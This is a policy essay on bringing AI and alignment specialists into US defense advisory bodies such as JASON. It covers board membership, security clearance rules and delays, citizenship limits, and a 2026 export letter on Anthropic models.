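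The Air Force board has just recruited from much the same places. The U.S. Air Force announced 14 appointments on July 20, 2026. The new members represent organizations including Iowa State University, Sandia National Laboratories, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the defense company RTX, Smith reported in *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (2026). Several previously held senior positions at Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, NASA or the Air Force's own research laboratory. Smith named no frontier AI lab among their past or present employers. A list of employers is only weak evidence of expertise, however, and some of the 14 may well know machine learning.

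People in these places often hold clearances already, and officials have seen their work. That makes these sensible places to look for someone who can review a radar or a satellite, but most alignment researchers work elsewhere.

### Replacing a whole board

The Pentagon's boards can turn over faster than JASON because the secretary can dismiss all their members. In 2025 the Pentagon dismissed the members of its advisory boards. It has since filled some of them in large batches, including the 18 people who started the merged Board. On June 29, 2026, it announced a new Defense Policy Board with a chairman, a vice chairman and 13 other members, among them the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). At two entrants a year, JASON would need seven and a half years to admit 15 people.

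The Science, Technology, and Innovation Board could start adding AI specialists without dismissing anyone, because after the May appointments it had 33 members and a limit of 40. Assuming no current member counts as an AI specialist, giving all seven empty seats to specialists would bring them to 17.5 percent of a full Board. To reach a third, the Board would need 14, so the secretary would also have to replace seven current members. He could do that within a year through the annual renewals.

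So far, fast turnover has brought in few people from AI research, at least among the 13 members in the table. An official who has to fill 18 seats quickly will tend to pick people he has heard of. The dismissals may also make recruiting harder, because a researcher considering unpaid work that requires a background check now knows that the Pentagon has ended everyone's service at once before. Even a member who stays in favor can normally serve only two terms in a row, or eight years at most, while a JASON member can stay for decades.

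### The case for breadth

There is a good argument for the present membership. The Pentagon argues, in the plan attached to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's charter, that a committee from many disciplines gives a broader understanding of complex issues. Military AI systems are parts of larger systems, so the boards also need members who understand the other parts. JASON's study of the rail gun, for example, needed people who could work out how large the gun would be, and expertise in machine learning would not have helped with that.

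Experience with secret programs matters too. Nikolich spent years assessing missile defenses, and Galambos is now chief architect of Golden Dome, according to the Board's *Jim Galambos*. If people like them reviewed the missile-warning model, they might know how often exercises set off false alarms and wonder whether the model's inputs included the exercise calendar. Gosler founded a program at Sandia to find vulnerabilities, which presumably taught him to distrust systems that seem to work. An alignment researcher coming straight from a lab would have none of this experience and might not know that the calendar existed.

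This is a convincing argument for keeping such people, but not against adding others. Someone can know that exercises cause false alarms without knowing how to detect that a model relies on the calendar, or how to fix it. A missile-defense expert could learn to do this, but probably not during one study.

Breadth also depends on which fields a board covers. A board can include experts in plasma physics, satellite navigation, biotechnology and espionage and still have little expertise on language models. If only one member has done machine-learning research, and that was two decades ago, nobody else on the board can check his judgment on the subject, and his colleagues may defer to him on questions he has never studied. Outside advisers are meant to prevent this problem in secret programs.

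The Pentagon's rules would allow it to add experts in alignment, the missing field. Under the membership plan, officials weigh candidates' backgrounds against the subjects they expect to assign, and they may change the membership when the work changes. The tasks announced so far have given them little reason to look for alignment researchers, but a written task about why military AI systems fail would give them a reason to do so.

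## Getting a security clearance

A researcher who knows how the missile-warning model might fail still needs a security clearance to examine it. A federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor the application, according to USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* (2026), a guide for government contractors.

Suppose JASON's management invites Dana, an imaginary 32-year-old US citizen who tests AI models for a nonprofit in Berkeley. She smoked cannabis most weekends in graduate school and stopped four years ago. She writes papers with colleagues in London and Toronto. JASON's contractor would handle her application. If the Pentagon wanted her for the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board instead, it would presumably sponsor her itself.

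### Which clearance an adviser needs

The two main clearance levels are Secret, for information whose leak could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret, for information whose leak could cause exceptionally grave damage. Someone with a Top Secret clearance needs a further review and approval to see sensitive compartmented information (SCI), though SCI is not a third level. The extra controls often protect the source of the intelligence, such as a satellite or a spy.

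The Department of Energy issues its own clearance, called Q, for work on nuclear weapons. Q is roughly equivalent to Top Secret and also covers Restricted Data, the legal category for information about weapon design and the production of nuclear material. The department judges applicants by the same criteria as other agencies but makes its own decisions.

Dana would need different access for different studies. A Secret clearance might be enough for a study of a language model that schedules aircraft repairs. The missile-warning study would probably require TS/SCI, because the model processes satellite data. If the National Nuclear Security Administration asked about AI in a weapons plant, she might need a Q clearance as well. TS/SCI is the sensible target for a general adviser on military AI.

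### The questionnaire and the investigation

Dana starts by filling in a long questionnaire about her jobs, finances, travel, foreign contacts, drug use and any trouble with the law. Mistakes on the form can delay her application. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a recruiter's guide to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), reports that 3.4 percent of applications were returned at this stage in early 2026, and that each return added an average of 12.5 days.

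DCSA conducts most of the government's background investigations. Investigators check records and may interview an applicant's employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, as a former intelligence official describes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. The CIA also gives its applicants a polygraph test. The government pays for all this, even when the applicant works for a contractor. A first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000, according to LawAI.

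### What adjudicators weigh

An official called an adjudicator then reads the file and decides whether Dana is an acceptable risk. Adjudicators across the executive branch use Security Executive Agent Directive 4, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that can mitigate it.

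Adjudicators consider the whole person, including what speaks in the applicant's favor, and don't use a scoring system. They ask how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, whether it is likely to happen again and whether somebody could use it for blackmail. A single problem can lead to a denial if it is serious enough. Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, so they can deny a clearance without showing that the applicant is dangerous.

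Past misconduct counts less against an applicant when it is old and fully disclosed. For example, a security researcher may have broken into a university server at 19 to prove that he could. The unauthorized entry counts against him, but if he is now 31, has never done it again and reports it fully, most of the relevant factors are in his favor. If he leaves it out and an investigator finds the disciplinary letter, he also has a recent offense, which is deliberately concealing a fact from the government.

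Some of the guidelines could affect AI specialists in ways they might not expect:

- Wealth with no visible source is a warning sign, so a researcher who made several million dollars from a lab's shares should be ready to document it. A legal source of income removes the concern.
- The rules on protected information extend to companies' secrets. A former lab employee who gave a journalist confidential documents about an unsafe model would have to explain that, however good the reason.
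- Working for an organization that publishes on defense or protected technology can raise a concern about outside activities. Dana's nonprofit might qualify. A security office can settle the matter by finding that her job doesn't conflict with her security duties.

Adjudicators can also approve someone despite an unresolved problem by recording an exception. One type requires extra safeguards, such as closer monitoring or limits on access.

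### Drug use

Several experts told LawAI that drug rules may disqualify or discourage people in places like Silicon Valley, where recreational use is more common. The rules treat current and past use very differently.

The Bond Amendment, a 2008 statute, bars agencies from giving a clearance to anyone who currently uses a controlled substance unlawfully, and Directive 4 allows no waiver. Federal law determines what is unlawful, so current cannabis use is disqualifying even if the cannabis was bought legally under California law.

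Directive 4 sets no fixed waiting period after drug use. Adjudicators can accept that the use was so long ago or so infrequent that it is unlikely to recur. They can also accept evidence that the applicant has stopped, such as a signed promise to abstain, with the clearance revoked if the promise is broken. Dropping drug-using friends also counts as evidence, but this is hard for someone whose housemates buy cannabis legally under state law.

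LawAI found that, in practice, agencies often treat drug use in the year before an application as disqualifying. Some show almost no tolerance for earlier use either, while others disregard anything more than a few years old. For marijuana, the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance in December 2021 that past recreational use is relevant but does not decide the case. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which rules on disputed clearances, noted this guidance in a 2026 decision.

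The Justice Department (2026) moved state-licensed medical marijuana and federally approved marijuana products from Schedule I, the most restricted class of drugs, to Schedule III in April 2026. In *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter concluded that clearance applicants and holders still may not use medical marijuana, even where their state permits it, unless the adjudicative guidelines change. Hearings on rescheduling marijuana more broadly were due to begin in June.

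In September, two members of Congress introduced a bill to stop agencies from refusing clearances over past marijuana use (Angell, 2026, *People Couldn't Be Denied Federal Jobs Or Security Clearances*). The bill would not help applicants who have used psychedelics. LSD, psilocybin and MDMA were all in Schedule I in early 2026 (Federal News Network, 2026, *What the executive order on marijuana reclassification means for security clearance holders*).

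The table applies these rules to some imaginary applicants. The outcomes are estimates, since each decision depends on the rest of the file.

| Applicant's history | Likely outcome |
|---|---|
| Smoked cannabis most weekends, stopped four years ago, reports it (Dana) | Probably approved, though a strict agency might object |
| Took psilocybin once, eight months ago, reports it | Risky now, better after a year has passed |
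| Smokes cannabis legally under California law and plans to continue | Refused, with no waiver available |
| Stopped four years ago but leaves it off the questionnaire | In more trouble than Dana if an investigator finds out |
| Took MDMA at a festival while holding a clearance | Could lose the clearance, because use while cleared is a separate concern |

### Refusals and people who never apply

It's hard to know how many AI researchers the drug rules exclude, because no agency appears to publish a current refusal rate for AI specialists or for drug use. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes individual decisions, but these come from disputed cases and don't show what share of all applicants fail. Agencies must record every disqualification under the Bond Amendment, so the government could count those, but the count would leave out people refused for past drug use.

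Even a reliable refusal rate would exclude people who never applied. Suppose officials approach 100 researchers. Forty decline because they assume their drug history rules them out, 60 apply, and adjudicators refuse three. The official refusal rate is 5 percent, but the government has lost 43 people. These numbers are invented, and the real split could be quite different.

The split matters because the remedies differ. LawAI proposes shorter look-back periods and more waivers for highly qualified AI specialists, which would help people whom adjudicators would otherwise refuse. But someone like Dana, who stopped four years ago and assumes she has no chance, mostly needs somebody to tell her the current rules. Neither remedy would help a researcher who doesn't want to give up cannabis.

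LawAI's evidence that clearance rules deter researchers comes from interviews with experts and doesn't include a count of those who stayed away. The rules plausibly put off a fair number of people in the Bay Area, but nobody seems to have measured how many, or how many of them would have been cleared.

### How long it takes

In 2025, LawAI estimated that a Secret clearance takes several months and TS/SCI takes at least six months, often closer to a year or more. Published figures for 2026 seem to conflict because they cover different people and different parts of the process.

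| What the figure measures | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor personnel, start to finish, all cases (latest) | 197 days | 243 days |
| Contractor personnel, start to finish, fastest 90 percent (October–December 2025) | 156 days | 227 days |
| Government-wide, start to finish (first-quarter report, fiscal 2026) | 104 days, later revised to 92 | 205 days |
| DCSA's investigation stage only, fastest 90 percent (April–June 2026) | 40 days | 60 days |
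| Government target, start to finish | 40 days | 75 days |

The first row gives DCSA's new averages, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. The second comes from the site's *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The two rows differ partly because DCSA used to leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Jones compiled the government-wide figures from official reports in *DCSA Processing Times*. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) explains that these figures are lower partly because they include large numbers of military recruits.

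The shortest published times cover only the investigation. They come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government. Investigation times for Top Secret cases have fallen from 157 days to 60. For contractors' Top Secret cases, though, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation, at 126 days compared with 97.

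An average that leaves out the slowest tenth of investigations can hide long delays. If the fastest 90 percent average 60 days and all of them average 97, the slowest tenth must average 430. The two published figures cover different groups of people, so 430 is only an illustration. But an AI researcher with many foreign contacts could easily be among the slow cases, and an average is of little use in predicting how long her investigation will take.

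None of these numbers is reliable to the day. A December 2025 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times were inaccurate, a third of them by more than 20 percent, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*. The backlog is also growing again. DCSA had about 98,000 investigations pending in January 2026 and more than 152,000 by that spring or early summer, according to the Performance Accountability Council. A new computer system for vetting was due in 2019, but the Pentagon now expects to finish it in 2027 or fiscal 2028, according to auditors' testimony to Congress in the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

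Dana would join JASON through a contractor, so 243 days is the best guide to her wait for a Top Secret clearance. If her case starts on October 1, she gets her answer around June 1, shortly before the summer session. If it starts on January 1, she gets it around September 1, after the session has ended, and has to wait until the next summer. Approval for SCI could add more time in either case.

### Interim clearances and transfers

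An expert might be able to start work before the final decision on her clearance. An agency can grant an interim clearance once it has checked her forms and found no obvious problem, and the full investigation continues while she works. This can shorten the wait by several months. One of LawAI's interviewees said the Pentagon had recently begun issuing interim clearances within days or weeks.

Some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that holders can do little real work. For example, if Dana could read Secret reports about the warning model but not the satellite data it receives, she could not properly test what determines its outputs.

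The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people being vetted can start work before the final decision. That figure includes people in federal jobs with no access to classified information, and only about half of agencies had supplied data the quarter before. Outside advisers can't count on early access to the most sensitive material, though the president can authorize it. In January 2025, President Trump authorized interim TS/SCI access for incoming officials for up to six months, according to Homeland Security News Wire.

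Once Dana has a clearance, other agencies should in principle accept it. But LawAI found that a transfer can take weeks or months, even when the new job requires the same level or a lower one. Agencies interpret the common standards differently, so one may accept her four years without cannabis while another wants to review them again. An agency that requires a polygraph may not accept a clearance from one that doesn't. An exception on her record could give a new agency another reason to hesitate.

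Clearance transfers within the Pentagon take about two days, but the Performance Accountability Council has no comparable figure for the whole government. This could matter a good deal at JASON, which works for several agencies. Dana might finish the Pentagon's study in July and still be waiting for an intelligence agency to let her start on its study.

### What a cleared researcher has to keep doing

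The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances about every five years. It now runs automated checks on their records under a system called continuous vetting. When a check finds something, such as an arrest, an official has to investigate. ClearanceJobs reports that an open case can stop a contractor's employee from moving to a new secret program, and that companies complain they have no reliable timetable for resolving these cases. The number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026.

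Cleared people also have reporting duties, which the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists under Security Executive Agent Directive 3. They generally have to report close or continuing relationships with foreigners, and to report foreign travel in advance. Dana would probably have to report a co-author in London whom she talks to every week and stays with when she visits, but not normally a stranger she chats with at a conference in Vienna. She can keep working with the co-author, but officials will know about the friendship and may ask about it under the guideline on foreign influence. For someone who goes to four conferences abroad each year, routine reporting means a few hours of forms and some loss of privacy. Her colleagues also lose a little privacy without having agreed to it.

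Prepublication review is probably the more serious burden. People with access to SCI sign an agreement to submit any writing that might draw on it for government review before they show it to anyone without clearance. The duty continues after they leave. Dana should not need review for a paper on a public chatbot that has nothing to do with her classified work.

A paper close to her secret work is the difficult case. Suppose that after the missile-warning study she wants to publish a general method for finding shortcuts like the exercise calendar. She may have had the idea two years earlier, but the paper could now hint that a real warning system has this flaw. She should submit it for review, but she can't tell her uncleared co-authors exactly why. Alignment researchers often publish quickly, sometimes as blog posts. A review of a few weeks could make her miss a conference deadline or let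 another group publish first.

Many JASON members have stayed for years while pursuing academic careers that depend on publishing, which is decent evidence that researchers can live with these duties. But this evidence comes only from people who accepted the terms, and a physicist's open research may be easier to keep separate from a study of rail guns than Dana's is from a study of language models. She could reduce the overlap by keeping dated notes of her ideas before each study, or by turning down secret projects too close to her next paper, though JASON would need her most on those projects.

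### Is clearance the main bottleneck?

The wait for clearance can stop an agency from bringing in people it needs now. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An expert who started the process on the first day of a three-week AI emergency would not be cleared in time to help.

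A standing advisory body is better placed because it can start early. If JASON began the process for three AI specialists every September, and each took eight months, three would be ready every summer, starting the next year. The wait would delay the first group without reducing the number who join each year. For the same reason, LawAI recommends clearing outside experts before a crisis.

Clearing people early has limits. A sponsor has to pay for the clearance and expect the person to need classified information, so an agency can't clear every promising researcher. Clearances also lapse if they go unused. A contractor's employee who goes more than 24 months without access needs a new one, which could affect a JASON member who skips a couple of summers. And nobody can anticipate every question. If agents in a secret network started behaving like the ones that attacked Hugging Face, JASON might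 want a specialist it had never thought of inviting, and that person would have to wait the full time for a clearance.

Slow processing is mostly a planning problem for a body like JASON, but it becomes a bottleneck when the body has to respond to something it didn't foresee. Planning ahead also can't help people whom the rules exclude until their circumstances change, such as a researcher who intends to keep using cannabis or one who isn't a US citizen.

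## Citizenship, foreign birth and access to secrets

An AI researcher born abroad can hold any US security clearance once she becomes a US citizen. Researchers who aren't US citizens generally can't hold one, however long they have lived in the United States. People often confuse the two groups in public debate, and so they read statistics on foreign-born researchers as if they counted researchers the government can't clear.

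### Four researchers from Toronto

JASON would like to recruit any of four imaginary researchers for the missile-warning study. All four were born in Toronto and are good at working out why language models give false explanations. The first two became US citizens, but the first gave up her Canadian citizenship while the second kept his Canadian passport. The third is a Canadian with a green card, which makes her a lawful permanent resident. The fourth, also a Canadian, works at a lab on a temporary visa.

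| Researcher | Security clearance | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen | Eligible at any level, including TS/SCI | Her ties to people and money in Canada |
| Dual citizen | Eligible at any level, including TS/SCI | The same ties, and how he uses his Canadian citizenship |
| Permanent resident | Not eligible | In rare cases, limited access for one project |
| Visa holder | Not eligible | The same, and some lab work may need an export license |

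President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) restricts eligibility for access to classified information, with narrow exceptions, to US citizens whose history shows loyalty, sound judgment and freedom from conflicting allegiances. It covers consultants and contractors' staff as well as federal employees, so it applies to both JASON and the Pentagon's Science, Technology, and Innovation Board.

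A permanent resident can stay in the country indefinitely and take almost any private job, but for clearance purposes the order treats her the same as a visa holder. ClearanceJobs explains that employers may lawfully ask candidates for cleared posts whether they are citizens, so JASON's contractor can find this out early.

### Ties abroad

The two citizens still have to satisfy an adjudicator, who will look at their ties to Canada under two guidelines in Directive 4. The order forbids discrimination by national origin, and neither guideline counts foreign birth as a concern in itself.

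The guideline on foreign influence covers people and interests that someone could use to pressure an applicant. A relative or friend abroad counts against the applicant if the contact creates a heightened risk of exploitation, manipulation or coercion. Adjudicators also consider the country, including whether it is known to target Americans for secrets. Parents who run a bakery in Toronto are unlikely to keep a naturalized citizen from holding a clearance.

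An American by birth can have a much harder case. For example, an alignment researcher from Ohio who has only ever held U.S. citizenship might have a wife who grew up in Shanghai. Her parents still live there, he talks to them every Sunday, and his father-in-law works for a state-owned chip company. He could argue that his ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that he would put its interests first, which the guideline accepts as a mitigating fact. The adjudicator might agree, but any doubt would count against him.

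The guideline still affects some groups more than others. A researcher born in China is more likely to have parents there and can't do much about where they live. Living arrangements can matter too, whatever the housemates' citizenship. A researcher who shares a group house in Berkeley with a visiting scholar from a Chinese military university should expect questions about it.

The guideline on foreign preference covers the applicant's own behavior. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, a second citizenship doesn't disqualify a US citizen unless there is an objective conflict with US interests or an attempt to conceal it. The same goes for exercising the rights of that citizenship, so the dual citizen from Toronto can vote in Canadian elections. He should disclose his Canadian passport when asked and use his American one to enter and leave the United States.

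Someone who got a clearance in 2010 might advise researchers to give up foreign passports that they can now keep. The 2005 guidelines treated exercising foreign citizenship as disqualifying, and ClearanceJobs (2017) called the new approach the one major change when Directive 4 took effect.

Work for a foreign government can also raise a concern. This matters in alignment because the UK AI Security Institute is one of the field's larger employers. A dual British and American citizen who had spent two years testing models there would have to explain the job. She would have good answers, since Britain poses a low security risk and adjudicators can accept foreign government work that US law allowed. A researcher who had worked for a Chinese state laboratory would find it much harder to reassure them.

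### Limited access for noncitizens

A permanent resident or visa holder might still get a limited access authorization, which lets a noncitizen see specified classified information without a clearance. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency needs a compelling reason to grant one, and the person needs special expertise. The access covers a specific program, project or contract and can't go beyond what the United States would release to the person's own country. Investigators must also be able to examine the last ten years of the person's life.

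Federal regulations (eCFR) set tighter rules for contractors, and these would presumably apply to JASON's members. The noncitizen must have unique or unusual skills that a particular contract urgently needs, and there must be no cleared or clearable US citizen readily available. A senior agency official must approve the request. Noncitizens can't get temporary access while they wait for a decision.

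Even a successful applicant can't see Top Secret information, intelligence, or nuclear information classed as Restricted Data. The authorization also excludes secrets that other governments have supplied, and information about how the United States protects its own communications. The table applies these limits to the Canadian permanent resident and some studies JASON might take on.

| Study | Could she take part? |
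|---|---|
| A model that schedules aircraft repairs, using Secret data that Canada may see | Possibly, if no suitable citizen is available |
| The missile-warning model | Not in the classified work, because the model uses satellite intelligence |
| AI in a nuclear weapons plant | Not in any part that involves Restricted Data |
| AI agents on a classified network | Probably not, because she would need to know how the network protects its messages |

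If she were a Chinese citizen, she would fail on the first study too, since the United States presumably releases almost no classified military data to China.

This kind of authorization suits a specialist with one rare skill and one job. JASON members move between programs, and they are valuable partly because they notice when a fault in one resembles a fault in another. A noncitizen member would need separate permission for each project and would have to leave the room whenever the discussion moved to one they weren't authorized to hear about.

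The sponsor would also struggle to meet the condition about available citizens by showing that only this Canadian will do, because there are American alignment researchers at METR, Redwood Research and the universities. The sponsor could reply that the citizens with the right experience all own shares in the lab whose model is under study. But the rule mentions only whether citizens are cleared or clearable, and an official might not count someone as unavailable because of a conflict of interest.

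The Board might have slightly more freedom to include non-citizens. Under the contractor rules, consultants who work directly for an agency follow that agency's own procedures, and the order lets an agency head make exceptions for substantial national security interests. A secretary of war who wanted a Canadian on one study could try to make such an exception, although the Pentagon's procedures may be no looser than the contractor rules.

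### What the workforce figures count

Estimates of how many AI researchers the citizenship rule excludes often start from a figure of about 70 percent. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* attributes it to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, which found that about this share of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

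CSET's figure includes naturalized citizens and US-born citizens who studied abroad. It is at best an upper limit on the share whose citizenship makes them ineligible for a clearance, because someone neither born nor educated abroad is almost certainly a US citizen. Suppose 70 of 100 leading researchers fit CSET's description, and five of those 70 are Americans by birth who studied abroad. The citizenship rule excludes 35 researchers if 30 of the 70 have naturalized, and 55 if only ten have.

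Other well-known figures are based on where researchers took their first degrees, which reveals even less about their citizenship. Just Security, citing the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, another think tank, reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had first degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The dates look doubtful, because the edition MacroPolo published in 2024 compared papers from the 2022 conference with papers from 2019. Just Security may have confused the year of publication with the year of the conference.

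The figure of 72 percent also appears in two sources with different meanings. According to Just Security's article, 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China work at US institutions. Kraus (2025), in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, estimates that 72 percent of elite AI researchers have undergraduate degrees from outside the United States. His figure isn't explicitly limited to researchers who work in the United States, so it may include some who never wanted an American clearance.

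Figures on doctorates come closer to measuring citizenship. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce* (Oschinski, Feldgoise, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that foreign nationals earned more than half of US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics between 2015 and 2017. Kraus says noncitizens still earn most US doctorates in AI-related fields.

But these figures record citizenship around the time of graduation, and many graduates stay. Among international students who finished computer science doctorates in 2017, 87 percent intended to remain in the United States. Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, so a Canadian who graduated in 2016 and got a green card in 2019 could have applied in 2024. The figures would count her as a foreign national, though she may now be eligible for TS/SCI.

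Country of birth affects how long this takes, because US law limits the share of green cards that go to people born in any one country. Kraus notes that applicants from India and China might wait years even after paying $1 million under the administration's proposed Gold Card program. About a third of elite AI researchers come from those two countries. The clearance rules treat someone born in India and someone born in Canada alike, but if the two leave the same doctoral program at the same time, they could become eligible for a clearance many years apart.

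None of these numbers covers alignment researchers separately, and their citizenship mix may differ from that of AI researchers in general. LawAI suspected that small nonprofits employ a higher share of citizens but had no count. Just Security notes that figures for individual companies aren't public. The labs could probably produce them easily, since US employers have to record the citizenship or immigration status that each new employee declares. If JASON's managers have a list of 20 candidates, they can ask each one about their citizenship without waiting for the labs' figures.

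### The June 2026 export letter

In June 2026, nationality briefly affected who could use two of the most capable AI models. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person, in any country, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from performing cybersecurity tasks. Lutnick didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, but he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

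Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its foreign employees also lost access.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a license. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies*. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that it didn't mention Fable 5. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, Miller (2026) reported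 in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The settlement doesn't prevent the department from sending a similar letter about the next model.

The letter drew on the deemed-export rule in the Export Administration Regulations. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country of nationality. For example, if an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague, that counts as an export to China. Aerospace and semiconductor companies have worked with the rule for decades. Mondaq describes Lutnick's use of it as novel because he treated access to a model as an export.

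Deemed-export rules let a company share its technology with a foreign colleague unless the government has restricted it, whereas nobody may see classified information without the government's permission. The export regulations don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so of the four researchers from Toronto, only the visa holder would normally need a license under such a letter. Neither she nor the permanent resident can get a clearance, and a license to use Mythos 5 wouldn't give the visa holder access to classified information.

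Nationality matters more under the export rules. Some exceptions let companies share controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses to share it with them.

Export controls can restrict what an advisory body shares even when the material is unclassified. If JASON prepares an unclassified version of the missile-warning problem for a Canadian professor, someone still has to check it for controlled technical data.

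The larger risk is to the supply of expertise. According to a report in The Information cited by Just Security, administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from the most advanced models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Under such a ban, a noncitizen would lose touch with unreleased models. If she became a citizen five years later, she would be eligible for a clearance, but her knowledge would be out of date.

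### Memorandum 11

A week before Lutnick's letter, the White House had taken a friendlier approach. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the companies' most advanced models. It listed help with personnel vetting as one possible form of partnership.

Just Security argues that federal help with vetting could make it easier for labs to keep their foreign staff. When a California employer hires an outside firm to investigate a job candidate, the candidate can request a copy of the report, so companies are reluctant to commission counterintelligence checks. A federal agency could do the check, keep the sensitive findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation.

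Passing this vetting would not give a permanent resident a clearance. She could go on testing dangerous capabilities at her lab, but she would be no more eligible to join the missile-warning study than before. JASON would probably benefit later. If she naturalized in 2029, the government might already know a good deal about her, although a security agency would still have to investigate her itself.

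### Should the rule change?

Defenders of the citizenship rule can point out that a foreign government has legal power over its citizens. China's 2017 intelligence law, for example, requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. A naturalized citizen with parents in Beijing may face pressure too, but she has made a permanent commitment to the United States, and American investigators can usually examine more of her adult life. A noncitizen who leaks a secret can also go home, and many countries don't extradite their own nationals.

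A fixed rule also protects security officials from pressure by their colleagues. Every sponsor thinks its own expert is exceptional. If officials could waive the citizenship requirement whenever a program manager called someone indispensable, they would spend a lot of time arguing with program managers, and some would give in. One bad decision could expose several programs, because members of an advisory body see more than one. Refusing does fairly little harm as long as a study needs only two or three alignment specialists and some alignment specialists are U.S. citizens.

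One argument for wider exceptions is that the citizenship rule doesn't measure individual risk. The researcher from Ohio with in-laws in Shanghai gets an individual judgment, but a Canadian who has lived in Berkeley for 15 years and whose only relatives abroad are in Toronto can't get one for a Top Secret study, even though she is very likely the smaller risk. Another is that immigration queues can easily last longer than a researcher's lab experience stays fresh.

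Neither Kraus nor Just Security argues for giving noncitizens clearances, but both prefer vetting to exclusion. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal trade secrets, and wants labs to respond with better cybersecurity and background checks, perhaps with government help. That argument is weaker for state secrets. A company loses some of its lead if a training method is stolen, but a government may have no quick way to fix a warning satellite once it has revealed how to fool it.

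Oschinski and colleagues want the Pentagon to recruit top AI talent from abroad, including from Chinese labs. They call the idea Project Paperclip 2.0, referring to the program that brought German rocket scientists to the United States after the Second World War. They note that the Pentagon uses only about 30 percent of the 100 visas set aside for researchers on its cooperative projects. Using the rest would be easy and probably worthwhile, but the recruits would still be many years from a clearance. When applying for one, anyone hired from a Chinese lab would face hard questions about foreign influence.

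A narrow change seems easier to defend than a general one. Officials could let a citizen of a close ally who has lived in the United States for at least ten years see Top Secret material for one named study. The agencies that own the intelligence would have to agree, and some would surely refuse. This would have little effect on who can be a regular member of JASON, but it could allow a Canadian with the right expertise to join the missile-warning study.

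### The émigrés of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project depended heavily on scientists who had left Europe. Today's rules would not have treated them all alike. The German-born Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and the Hungarian-born physicist Edward Teller both became US citizens in 1941, two years before the laboratory opened, so both would have met the citizenship requirement. But Teller's parents and sister were still in Budapest, and Hungary was at war with the United States. An adjudicator applying the foreign-influence guideline could easily have refused him a clearance.

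Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen in December 1942, when he led the team that started up the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. The United States was at war with Italy, so a limited access authorization, which covers only what the government is willing to show the holder's country, would have been useless to him. Without a special exception, the citizenship rule would have kept him out until he naturalized in July 1944, a year before the first bomb test. His case is a good argument for letting agency heads make exceptions, but a weaker one for making them often, since few advisers are as hard to replace as Fermi was.

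Klaus Fuchs is the obvious counterexample. He was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933, started spying for the Soviet Union in 1941 and became a British subject in 1942. He later worked at Los Alamos and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Today's citizenship rule would have barred him if he had applied as an individual.

But Fuchs came to the United States in December 1943 as part of a British government mission, and the Americans accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted its people. The United States still shares secrets with allied governments under separate agreements, so the citizenship rule does not fully close the route he took.

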